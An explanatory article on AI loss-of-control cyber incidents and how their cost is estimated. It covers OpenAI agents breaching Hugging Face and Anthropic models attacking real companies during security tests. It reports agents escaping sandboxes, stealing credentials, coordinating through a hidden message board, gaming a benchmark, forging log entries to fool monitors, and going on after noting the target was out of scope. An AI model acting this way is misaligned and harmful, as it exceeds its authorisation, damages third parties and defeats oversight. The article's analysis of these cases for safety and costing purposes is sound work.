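# Cybersecurity incidents caused by loss of control over AI systems, and how their economic cost is estimated

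## What counts as a loss-of-control cyber incident, and what counts as its cost

A loss-of-control cyber incident occurs when an AI system gains access to, alters, exposes or disables computer systems or data without its operator, the firm or person running it, intending it to. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that it emerged in September that another OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research. Townsend's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reports that, in response, the standards institute NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency listed ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, handling and reporting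 such events. BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) describes how insurers are trying to work out whether an autonomous AI system counts as an "attacker" under a traditional cyber policy, and who is liable for the loss.

There is no long record of loss-of-control cyber incidents from which to calculate an average cost, so anyone estimating it has to borrow from related fields' data and methods, including surveys of breached firms, records of losses, and models of how a system outage affects a company's income. How well these apply depends on what counts as an incident and what counts as a cost.

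### Agents, sandboxes and credentials

An AI model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The program gives the model a goal and a list of the tools. The model produces a command, the program runs it and feeds back the result, and the model produces the next command. This can go on for hundreds of steps without a person choosing any of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that errors by agents are more dangerous than errors in a chat window because an agent's mistake can do harm before anyone can step in.

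Developers often run agents inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agents from reaching other systems. A credential is a password, key or token that proves its holder may access a computer system. Programs have credentials too, often stored in plain files, so an agent with permission to read a folder may find a credential for a system that nobody meant it to access.

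A data breach is unauthorised access to protected data, or disclosure of it, even if no one ever misuses the data. An outage is a period in which a system that people depend on does not work. A firm pays investigators and lawyers after a breach and loses sales during an outage, but one incident can involve both. If an agent gets out of its sandbox, finds a credential and uses it to read customer records on another company's server, that company has suffered a breach. If the company then takes the server offline for three days to investigate, it has an outage too.

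### Two definitions, and a deleted database

Researchers and lawmakers disagree about how severe a situation must be to count as "loss of control". The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets a low threshold. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* uses the term for risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report set a much higher threshold, requiring that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control".

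*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares these two definitions and includes an example that meets only one of them. A coding agent wiped a company's production database (the live one its business runs on) despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The event meets the European definition because the people in charge could not reliably direct the agent. It does not count as a loss of control under the Safety Report's definition because regaining control was simple.

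The 2026 edition changes the wording but not the conclusion. Regaining control must now be "either extremely costly or impossible", and the text expressly distinguishes such scenarios from today's unintended AI behaviour, which it discusses under reliability. The new wording also covers situations that people can recover from, but only at enormous expense. Stix and colleagues had pointed out that the older phrase, "no clear path", left it open whether these count. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older phrase.

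Taken literally, the European Code's wording means that a model that cheats to get a high score on a test is already out of control, which is another of Stix and colleagues' examples. A US Senate bill of September 2025 is broader still. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) summarises it as covering, among other things, any system that operates beyond its intended scope. Stix and colleagues worry that, without an agreed definition, people will raise false alarms over lesser events and so make the graver danger look like a fantasy. However, the Code lists loss of control as a *systemic* risk, and the essential characteristics of a systemic risk include a significant impact on the EU market and the potential to spread at scale, which one deleted database would hardly have.

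The high bar, on the other hand, leaves almost no incidents to count, and no recorded costs on which to base an estimate. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of the abilities and tendencies an AI system would need to resist human correction. They judged the case for that kind of loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that evidence exists but comes mostly from artificial settings. Their review covers systems released up to mid-2025, so it excludes the incidents of 2026.

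Some definitions fall in between. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, at the Institute for Security and Technology, require that the operator be unable to prevent, constrain or revert the unwanted outcome. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) covers AI agents working inside the company that built them. Under its definition, control is lost when people can no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. Including timing seems right for computer intrusions, because an operator who can switch an agent off only after it has spent two days inside someone else's servers had little control over it.

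A low threshold is more useful for counting costs, so this section's definition includes incidents regardless of how hard it was to regain control, and treats that difficulty as something to measure. The drawback is that the definition also includes small mishaps. For example, the Safety Report's table of reliability problems lists an agent that sent a user's private image to an outside tool, which counts because it exposed data in a way the operator did not intend.

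### Severity, persistence and three degrees

Stix and colleagues measure loss of control along two dimensions, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both keeping the AI system from doing anything further and stopping the harmful process it has already started. For example, someone may shut an agent down within a minute, while strangers continue to get in using a password that the agent posted on a public website. Stix and colleagues don't count clean-up afterwards as part of persistence. Clean-up still costs money, so a persistence rating alone isn't enough to determine what an incident cost.

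On these two dimensions they distinguish three degrees, using money as a rough stand-in for both:

- **Deviation** is an event that causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as in the extinction of humanity.

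The deleted database counts as a deviation. Uuk and colleagues restate the middle degree as high severity with low persistence, which is milder than the original definition, where containment is hard. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between degrees are not sharp. A more practical weakness is that the scheme has no category for an event that does little harm but is very hard to end, such as a forgotten copy of an agent's code running on a few rented machines. Such events are an ordinary nuisance for security teams and can take up a lot of paid time.

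Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also have a scale, from level 0 to level 5, but it grades the general situation rather than single events. Level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point the same way. Level 3 means consistent patterns across different deployments, and level 4 means widespread incidents and measurable harm. The scale is closer to a measure of how common the problem has become than of what any one incident costs.

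### Misuse, ordinary failure and loss of control

Many cyber incidents involve AI without being losses of control. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations in order to spy on them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. This was still misuse rather than loss of control, because people chose the targets and intended the break-ins. The European Code covers this danger in a separate category, "cyber offence", which includes lowering the barriers for people who could not otherwise mount an attack, as well as other help to attackers.

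Other incidents don't involve AI. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed, by Microsoft's count, about 8.5 million Windows computers. The crashes were also unintended, but the update did the same thing on every machine it reached, and no system was choosing what to do next, so this was an ordinary software failure. Carlucci and colleagues make the same distinction inside AI companies, where they consider common software faults and security lapses only if these plausibly weaken people's control over what the AI is changing.

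It is a loss of control when an agent breaks into a third party's system while pursuing its assigned task, because its operator wanted the task done but did not want the break-in. The Australian case, as ITPro describes it, is an example, since the agent's assignment was research. The classification depends on human intention. Uuk and colleagues likewise use "unintentional" to mean that no person intended the loss of control, leaving aside any aims the AI might be said to have.

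The system's aims do matter to whoever has to stop it. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes adversarial loss of control, where a system works to undermine human control, from accidental loss of control, which arises from structural causes such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow. It recommends escalating countermeasures for adversarial cases and automatic circuit-breakers for accidental ones. An agent that bypasses a barrier only to finish its task fits neither type well. It evades a restriction, as an adversary would, but it may stop when told to. Gruetzemacher is writing about catastrophes, though, so it may be unfair to apply his categories to smaller events.

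Some cases are hard to classify, and the most common are probably those in which an agent has too much access. If a firm lets an agent change anything in its live systems and asks it to tidy up, and the agent deletes records the firm needed, it is debatable whether the firm lost control or handed it over. Evgeny Zaretskov, a security chief whom ITPro interviewed, puts the responsibility on the company, which "decided what authority to give it". The event still counts under the definition above because the operator did not intend the deletion. But the remedy is the long-established security principle of least privilege, which is to give every user and program only the permissions the job needs. One could also fairly describe the event as an access-control failure in which the user happened to be an AI, so two people compiling lists of AI incidents could reasonably disagree about whether to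 include it.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. An outsider hides instructions in a web page or a database, and when the agent reads them during its work, they cause it to act against its user's wishes. The outsider intended this result even though the operator did not, but the difference hardly matters to the victim, whose data are stolen either way. An operator-based definition includes these events, but they are also attacks, so adding a count of AI incidents to a count of cyberattacks would count them twice.

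Security tests are also hard to classify. A developer may instruct an agent to attack a practice target and find that it has attacked a real company. Although the developer wanted an intrusion, it seems reasonable to call this loss of control, because the developer authorized an attack only on the practice target.

### Who pays, and for what

An incident can have four kinds of cost. Response and repair costs cover investigating the incident, rebuilding damaged systems, replacing stolen credentials and notifying people whose data leaked. Lost business is the income a firm loses while its systems are down and when customers leave afterwards. Legal and regulatory costs are fines, settlements and lawyers' fees. External costs fall on people or firms other than the firm that was breached and the one whose AI caused the breach.

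External costs are defined by who bears them, unlike the other categories, which are defined by what the money was spent on. It is clearer to record the bearer and the type of spending separately. The table gives typical examples.

| Type of cost | The victim | The AI's operator | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response and repair | Investigation, rebuilt servers, new credentials | Review of the agents' logs, new safeguards | Customers of the victim who must replace their own keys |
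| Lost business | Sales missed during an outage, customers who leave | Paused products or training, customers who leave | Firms that cannot work while the victim's service is down |
| Legal and regulatory | Lawsuits from customers, fines for poor security | Settlements with victims, fines | Time of courts and regulators |

Cost estimates for most cyberattacks include little about the operator's own costs, because the operator is a criminal who does not report them. In an AI incident, the party that caused the harm may be a large company, and some of its costs, such as a pause in training, have no counterpart in older records of breaches.

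Adding up the cells overstates the cost to society, because some payments only move money from one party to another. Suppose an agent's intrusion costs a hosting company \$2 million in investigation and repair and \$1 million in lost profit, half of which goes to a rival that picks up its customers. The hosting company's other customers spend \$3 million replacing their keys, and a regulator fines the agent's operator \$4 million. These losses add up to \$10 million, but the treasury has gained the fine and the rival has gained \$0.5 million, so society is \$5.5 million worse off. If the operator pays the hosting company \$3 million in compensation, the hosting company's net cost drops to zero and the operator's rises to \$7 million, but the social cost doesn't change. The figures are invented and leave out lawyers' time, which is a real cost. An insurance payout also changes only who bears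 the loss, and a total of insured losses includes only the part that policies covered.

Carlucci and colleagues also separate the levels because the same incident may cause one kind of loss for the developer and quite another for society. If someone copies a company's AI model, the company loses intellectual property, and everyone else may have to live with a powerful system spreading without supervision. The company's accounts won't include that wider harm, so an estimate based only on the victim's or operator's accounts can understate the cost to society even when every entry is correct.

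### Frequency times cost

The expected cost of loss-of-control incidents in a year is the number of incidents one expects multiplied by the average cost of one:

$$\text{expected yearly cost} = \text{frequency} \times \text{mean cost per incident}$$

The average must be the mean. If ninety-nine incidents in a year cost \$100,000 each and one more costs \$1 billion, the median is \$100,000. Multiplying that by a hundred gives \$10 million, but the true total is just over \$1 billion. Losses are called heavy-tailed when a few huge cases make up most of the sum. Their mean is very hard to estimate from a small sample, which will probably miss the huge cases. It also helps to apply the formula separately to small, large and catastrophic incidents and add the results, because what people know about each is so different.

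The two factors need different evidence. For the cost of an incident one can look at what past victims spent, and an incident without AI may be a fair guide if the damage is similar: a server costs about the same to rebuild whoever broke into it. How often human criminals break into companies, by contrast, is no guide to how often agents will. For that one has to count AI incidents, or else build up the number from its parts:

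$$\text{frequency} = \text{agent runs per year} \times P(\text{leaves its bounds}) \times P(\text{reaches a real system} \mid \text{leaves its bounds})$$

Laboratory tests can inform the middle term but are of little use for the other two, which depend on how many agents people deploy and what those agents can access.

There are few direct counts of these incidents. Manifold Security, a company that sells security for AI systems, keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* puts the ledger's total on 30 October at 59, for incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. That is roughly 47 a year, which is surely too low. The median delay between an incident and its disclosure was 70 days, so many incidents from late August onwards had probably not been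 disclosed yet, and the median covers only those that had been. According to ITPro, the agent-related breaches under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic may number in the tens of thousands. If even a small part of these turn out to be real intrusions, the public count is too low by a factor of ten or more.

There are no catastrophic cases to count. Carlucci and colleagues note that analysts of AI-assisted cyberattacks can break an attack into standard steps and draw on decades of experience to estimate the probability of each. For catastrophic loss of control, they find that there is no agreed list of steps, that tests of AI tendencies are too immature to supply the probabilities, and that the historical rate is zero. A zero over a short period is weak evidence of a low rate. If an event has never happened in *T* years, and we assume a constant rate, any rate up to about 3/*T* a year is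 compatible with the record at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For example, two years without a catastrophe are compatible with a rate of up to about 1.5 a year.

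## The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers, took credentials, private data and source code, and gained administrative control over parts of its infrastructure. OpenAI had not told the agents to do this, and did not realise until July 20 that they were responsible. This is the best documented case of its kind because Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outsiders have each published an account.

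Hugging Face published a forensic timeline on July 27, and *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints its summary. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on agent logs they had examined at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

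### Warnings inside OpenAI, May to July 7

OpenAI ran its tests in a sandbox that was supposed to isolate agents from the internet. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a package server, an internal machine that fetches software from outside and keeps copies. The server ran JFrog's Artifactory. Many agents shared it and could leave files on it for each other to find, and flaws in it gave them a route to the internet.

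On May 8, an agent in a training run needed online files for a spreadsheet task but could not open them. It tried to make the package server fetch them and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking other agents to upload a protein database it lacked. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into what OpenAI calls a message board. By May 26, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the server. Around then, an internal team noticed an agent using the board, as well as unauthorized internet access.

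Also on May 26, agents in unrelated research found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had left publicly exposed. They used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and then run a small relay program there. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach. But the agents used strangers' accounts without permission, so it would be a separate incident under a strict count.

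A month later, agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they must find and exploit weaknesses in software. On June 26 they gained administrator rights over the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and a path into the network, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. Late on July 4, heavy traffic from the agents took the server down.

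Responders investigating the outage on July 5 found an administrator account that an agent had created. They took the server offline, had a replacement running early on July 6, and reported the flaw to JFrog. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7. It says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know of the message board, or see why it mattered, even though on-call staff had identified it nine days earlier. This first episode also had costs, because an internal service was down for about a day, staff had to investigate and repair it on July 5 and 6, and some tests were paused.

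### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

The rebuild kept the agents off the internet for less than two days. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, they reached it again through another flaw in the same product. The new round of tests had started tens of thousands of agents, many of which could run for days. By that evening, some of them had set up a new message board by writing messages into the names of folders on the package server.

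On July 9, agents took over a sandbox that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online without requiring a login. This let them run programs and send requests from outside OpenAI's network. The next day, an agent looking for test material found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board.

Early on July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset to Hugging Face that it had built to make the company's servers reveal some of their settings when they processed it. These included credentials for Hugging Face's live systems. That afternoon, an agent used a different weakness to run its own commands on a worker, one of the programs that process users' datasets. Agents went on to run code on 41 workers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrative access in several clusters, which are groups of machines managed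 as a unit.

On July 12, agents used stolen keys to join Hugging Face's private network and downloaded source code overnight. On July 13, one of them altered a private code repository and opened a request to merge the change. The change never reached any software that Hugging Face released or ran for its users.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13, but the attack had already lost most of its force. At around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, but don't know which or why. The agents might have done much more damage if they had kept running, so the recorded damage may be a poor guide to what a similar attack would do.

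### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish. The company did not know whose system it was. According to SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, Hugging Face thought the agents ran on software built for security research. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

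At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity around the package server. Agents in newer test runs were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, some using keys that earlier agents had left behind. This was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took full control of a machine outside their sandbox.

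While cleaning up on July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to help revoke them and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

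Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on July 20, could not name the agent's operator. A list of incidents compiled that morning would have recorded the breach as a cyberattack by an unknown party. The companies linked it to OpenAI's agents because OpenAI was examining its own logs, recognised credentials in them as another company's, and got in touch. Many operators would not have done all of that, so some losses of control are probably recorded as ordinary attacks.

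OpenAI has since extended a system that monitors agents' written reasoning. It says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI is judging in hindsight and missed the earlier signs.

### Scale and duration

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board that Wijk and colleagues studied. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other 5 per cent or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, with its cyber safeguards switched off for the test.

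In the summary that Schneier reprints, Hugging Face describes a single agent. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, partly from logs that the agents had left on the sandbox at Modal. A diagram in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* shows that 7,677 of them, or 44 per cent, took place on July 11. The true number of actions is probably higher, because the total covers only those that Hugging Face could recover. The total also includes the preparations on other companies' machines.

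An estimate of how often such events happen should count this breach as one event with one main victim, because the 700 attacking agents did not each decide separately to break the rules. One agent posted a working method and hundreds followed. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in. OpenAI had started at least tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. If OpenAI had run the same agents without a shared server, there might have been no breach.

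The published accounts also give several different durations, because they measure different things.

| Stated duration | What it covers | Start and end (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Four and a half days | Every action that Hugging Face recovered, including preparations elsewhere | July 9, 02:28, to July 13, 14:14 |
| About four days | Activity on the message board that Wijk and colleagues studied | Late July 8 into July 13 |
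| Two and a half days | Time inside Hugging Face's own systems | Early July 11 to July 13 |
| Under 13 hours | From code on one worker to administrative access | Afternoon of July 11 to early July 12 |

skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the phrase "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure" from Hugging Face's own timeline. This fits the 2.4 days between the first leak of server settings, at 04:38 on July 11, and the last recovered action. Of the four intervals, this is the most useful for estimating the cost of Hugging Face's clean-up, because it shows investigators which days of logs to search. For OpenAI, a longer interval matters, the almost twelve days from when the agents reached the internet on July 8 to when responders began to stop the tests.

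### What the agents took

Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, and that the names and files of all five pointed to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar test. The only customer records the agents read were technical data about search queries. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets.

The losses inside Hugging Face were wider. OpenAI's list includes four private code repositories, credentials for the production databases, several kinds of token for the staff messaging system, keys to cloud accounts and the company network, and dozens of keys to other firms' services. The largest file OpenAI mentions is a private 731-megabyte CyberGym archive that belonged to a Hugging Face user.

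Agents moved some of this material through public datasets. They collected results from the hijacked workers in a Hugging Face dataset that was public at the time, and they uploaded a smaller private archive, in encrypted pieces, to another public dataset. OpenAI doesn't say whether any outsider downloaded these files. It would therefore have been rash for Hugging Face to assume that only OpenAI had the credentials, and replacing a stolen key costs about the same whether or not anyone uses it.

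### Why the agents did it

The agents appear to have been trying to cheat on a test called ExploitGym. Each task hides a string, called a flag, which an agent can obtain by breaking into a target program through a specified weakness. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, and OpenAI's models have never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks make up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

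Within hours of setting up the main board, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could calculate the correct flag for any task. They kept looking for a better way to cheat because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a second check would examine how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated, without breaching Hugging Face.

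Hugging Face could see only its own side of the breach, and inferred that the agents' goal was to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think the main goal was to find out how the scoring program worked. They used an AI model to classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It labelled the scoring program as the main motive for about 60 agents, and the solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. They say the two motives were often hard to tell apart, though the difference matters little for most purposes because both amount to cheating.

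Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of the task OpenAI had authorised. One acknowledged this and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents ruled out some actions. One vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering. Another had a key that could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it that way. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that alerted anyone.

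OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. It reviewed past training runs and found that agents had earned rewards for cheating and for probing the systems around them, and that they did both more often as training went on. It also says that the test lacked the safeguards it uses in its products. In an evaluation it designed after the breach, agents' tendency to break into the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the normal ChatGPT instructions and software in place. If that figure is accurate, the July tests are a poor basis for estimating how often commercial agents do this. However, no outside group has checked the figure, and other companies' agents may have weaker safeguards.

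The agents' goal also affected the cost of the breach. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues describe a demand for money or deliberate destruction of Hugging Face's data, both of which make many criminal attacks so expensive. An equally deep intrusion by agents with a different task, such as freeing up storage space, could have cost far more.

### The limits of the evidence

OpenAI limited the investigation by Wijk and colleagues to the period from June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, nearly all about how the agents behaved. The message boards in May, the break-in at OpenAI on July 19 and the quality of OpenAI's response were out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they admit that while drafting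 they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

The team spent six days on site over three visits. At first it had about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI estimated covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300. To test how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and were able to identify the agent behind 99 of them. The finding that about 1,200 agents used the board is therefore based on nearly complete data, although the number that joined the attack depends on an AI model's reading of the transcripts.

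Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. These entries were all small, obvious trials, and a more careful forgery would be harder to spot. Agents trying to fool the imagined second check had developed ways to make the log show one command while a different one ran.

Three people also could not read everything, since many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose.

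The biggest gap for estimating costs is that the investigators were not asked to assess the extent of the breach. What is known about the damage therefore comes from Hugging Face and OpenAI, which both have commercial reasons to understate it. Their accounts support each other where they overlap. The matching credentials, for instance, are strong evidence that both companies were investigating the same event, but they can't show that either company's list of stolen material is complete. Some details also differ between sources. OpenAI counts 14 working user credentials in the July 10 find, while Wijk and colleagues mention two.

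### The repair work

Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor OpenAI's report gives a cost for the breach, but the accounts do list work that somebody had to pay for. The Hugging Face column below draws mainly on eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, and the OpenAI column draws mainly on OpenAI's report.

| Job | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the intrusion | Closed the weaknesses in its data processing, removed the agents, had Modal lock them out of the hijacked sandbox | Stopped the tests, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had made, disabled 311 message-board folders |
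| Credentials | Replaced the stolen ones | Revoked those affected |
| Rebuilding | Rebuilt the affected infrastructure | Rebuilt a cluster, a database and storage systems, and removed the package server from the test environment |
| Investigation | Hired forensic experts, reconstructed 17,600 actions, reported the attack to law enforcement | Hired lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike, hosted the METR and Redwood team |
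| Prevention | Improved its detection of malicious activity | Tightened network limits, extended monitoring of agents' reasoning |
| Paused work | | Stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives on July 25 |

Rebuilding is probably among the larger costs for Hugging Face, and the hardest to estimate from outside. The minimum was to rebuild the 41 workers, but the agents also had administrative access to whole clusters, and a careful company might rebuild everything they could have reached. Rebuilding the "affected infrastructure" could have taken a few days' work or several months', depending on how cautious the company's engineers were.

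Wijk and colleagues estimate that their six-day part of the investigation used about \$400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The cost to OpenAI would be lower than this list price, since it was using its own computers. Still, the figure gives an idea of the cost of reading the logs of a thousand long-running agents. Few victims of an ordinary break-in have that much material to go through, and a smaller operator might not be able to afford the analysis.

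The breach also created work for others. Users whose credentials the agents had found needed new ones, and Hugging Face needed new keys to other firms' services. Modal's customer had to clean up its sandbox, and a user of another hosting service, which OpenAI doesn't name, had to clean up an account the agents had used to store stolen files. Legal costs may follow. Schneier asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and compares the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread out of its author's control in 1988.

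JFrog had to repair its product, and companies that run their own copy of the package server have to install the update. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counts eight vulnerabilities that JFrog credits to OpenAI in its release notes. The cost of the breach should not include all of that work, because the flaws already existed and JFrog's customers would have had to install a fix whenever someone found them. If criminals would otherwise have found the flaws first, the early discovery saved those customers money.

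## Other recorded incidents, and what their records leave out

Two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests for similar cases, and by the next day it had found three. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes how its Claude models broke into the live systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in and withdrew part of its explanation for the first three.

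### Four break-ins from one supplier's tests

All four happened in tests that an outside firm, Irregular, had built for Anthropic. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden string. The instructions didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. They stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, as is usual in such tests.

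In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target, and it made this mistake in four separate runs. Anthropic said in July that the model had extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September, it reported more serious harm from the run it had studied most closely, in which the model downloaded every user's email address, copied chat histories and deleted a user account. The model continued until the company's server stopped responding. Anthropic doesn't explain why the server stopped responding, so the company may have had an outage as well as a breach.

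Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry where programmers get most Python software. Registering required an email address, and the model spent much of the run looking for a phone number so it could open an email account, and for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 computers ran it before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. Anthropic now believes that all 15 computers belonged to security vendors that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. If so, most of the vendors probably had little to clean up.

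In the third case, the practice target of an unreleased research model shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for it, scanned about 9,000 other targets, and broke into an unrelated company's systems, where it downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. It stopped when it identified the company as real. Anthropic then re-ran the model from that moment, for up to ten more actions each time, and it backed off in only 5.5 per cent of the re-runs, so the damage could easily have been greater.

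The fourth case, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort it, but the abort command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into a third party's computer, where a password in a file gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to enter and read one person's personal information. A working abort command might have prevented this. When Anthropic re-ran the third case and gave the research model a way to give up without penalty, the model gave up every time, within four turns of finding its target gone.

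Anthropic initially missed the January case because its search of 141,006 test runs, which used AI agents, overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the case in August while gathering material for METR, which has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of "similar or worse severity", so there may have been milder ones.

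Anthropic has also changed its explanation. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of a simulation. It now says it relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. In one experiment, it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of these outputs to be signs of a real system, but the model's written reasoning during the incident had clearly contained that judgement for about 1 per cent. This matters for estimating how often such incidents will happen, because a company can close an open network connection once, but a model that explains away inconvenient evidence may do so in any set-up. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody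 has told the model to attack anything.

### Cases at other developers

Much less is public about the cases at Meta and Google. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026), Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had broken into an outside organisation's systems during a security test, after a misconfiguration gave it internet access. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reports that a Google Gemini model also got out of a test environment and accessed real systems. Cross mentions three outside companies but does not make clear whether Google's model, Anthropic's models or both reached that many.

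Some incidents occur without a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

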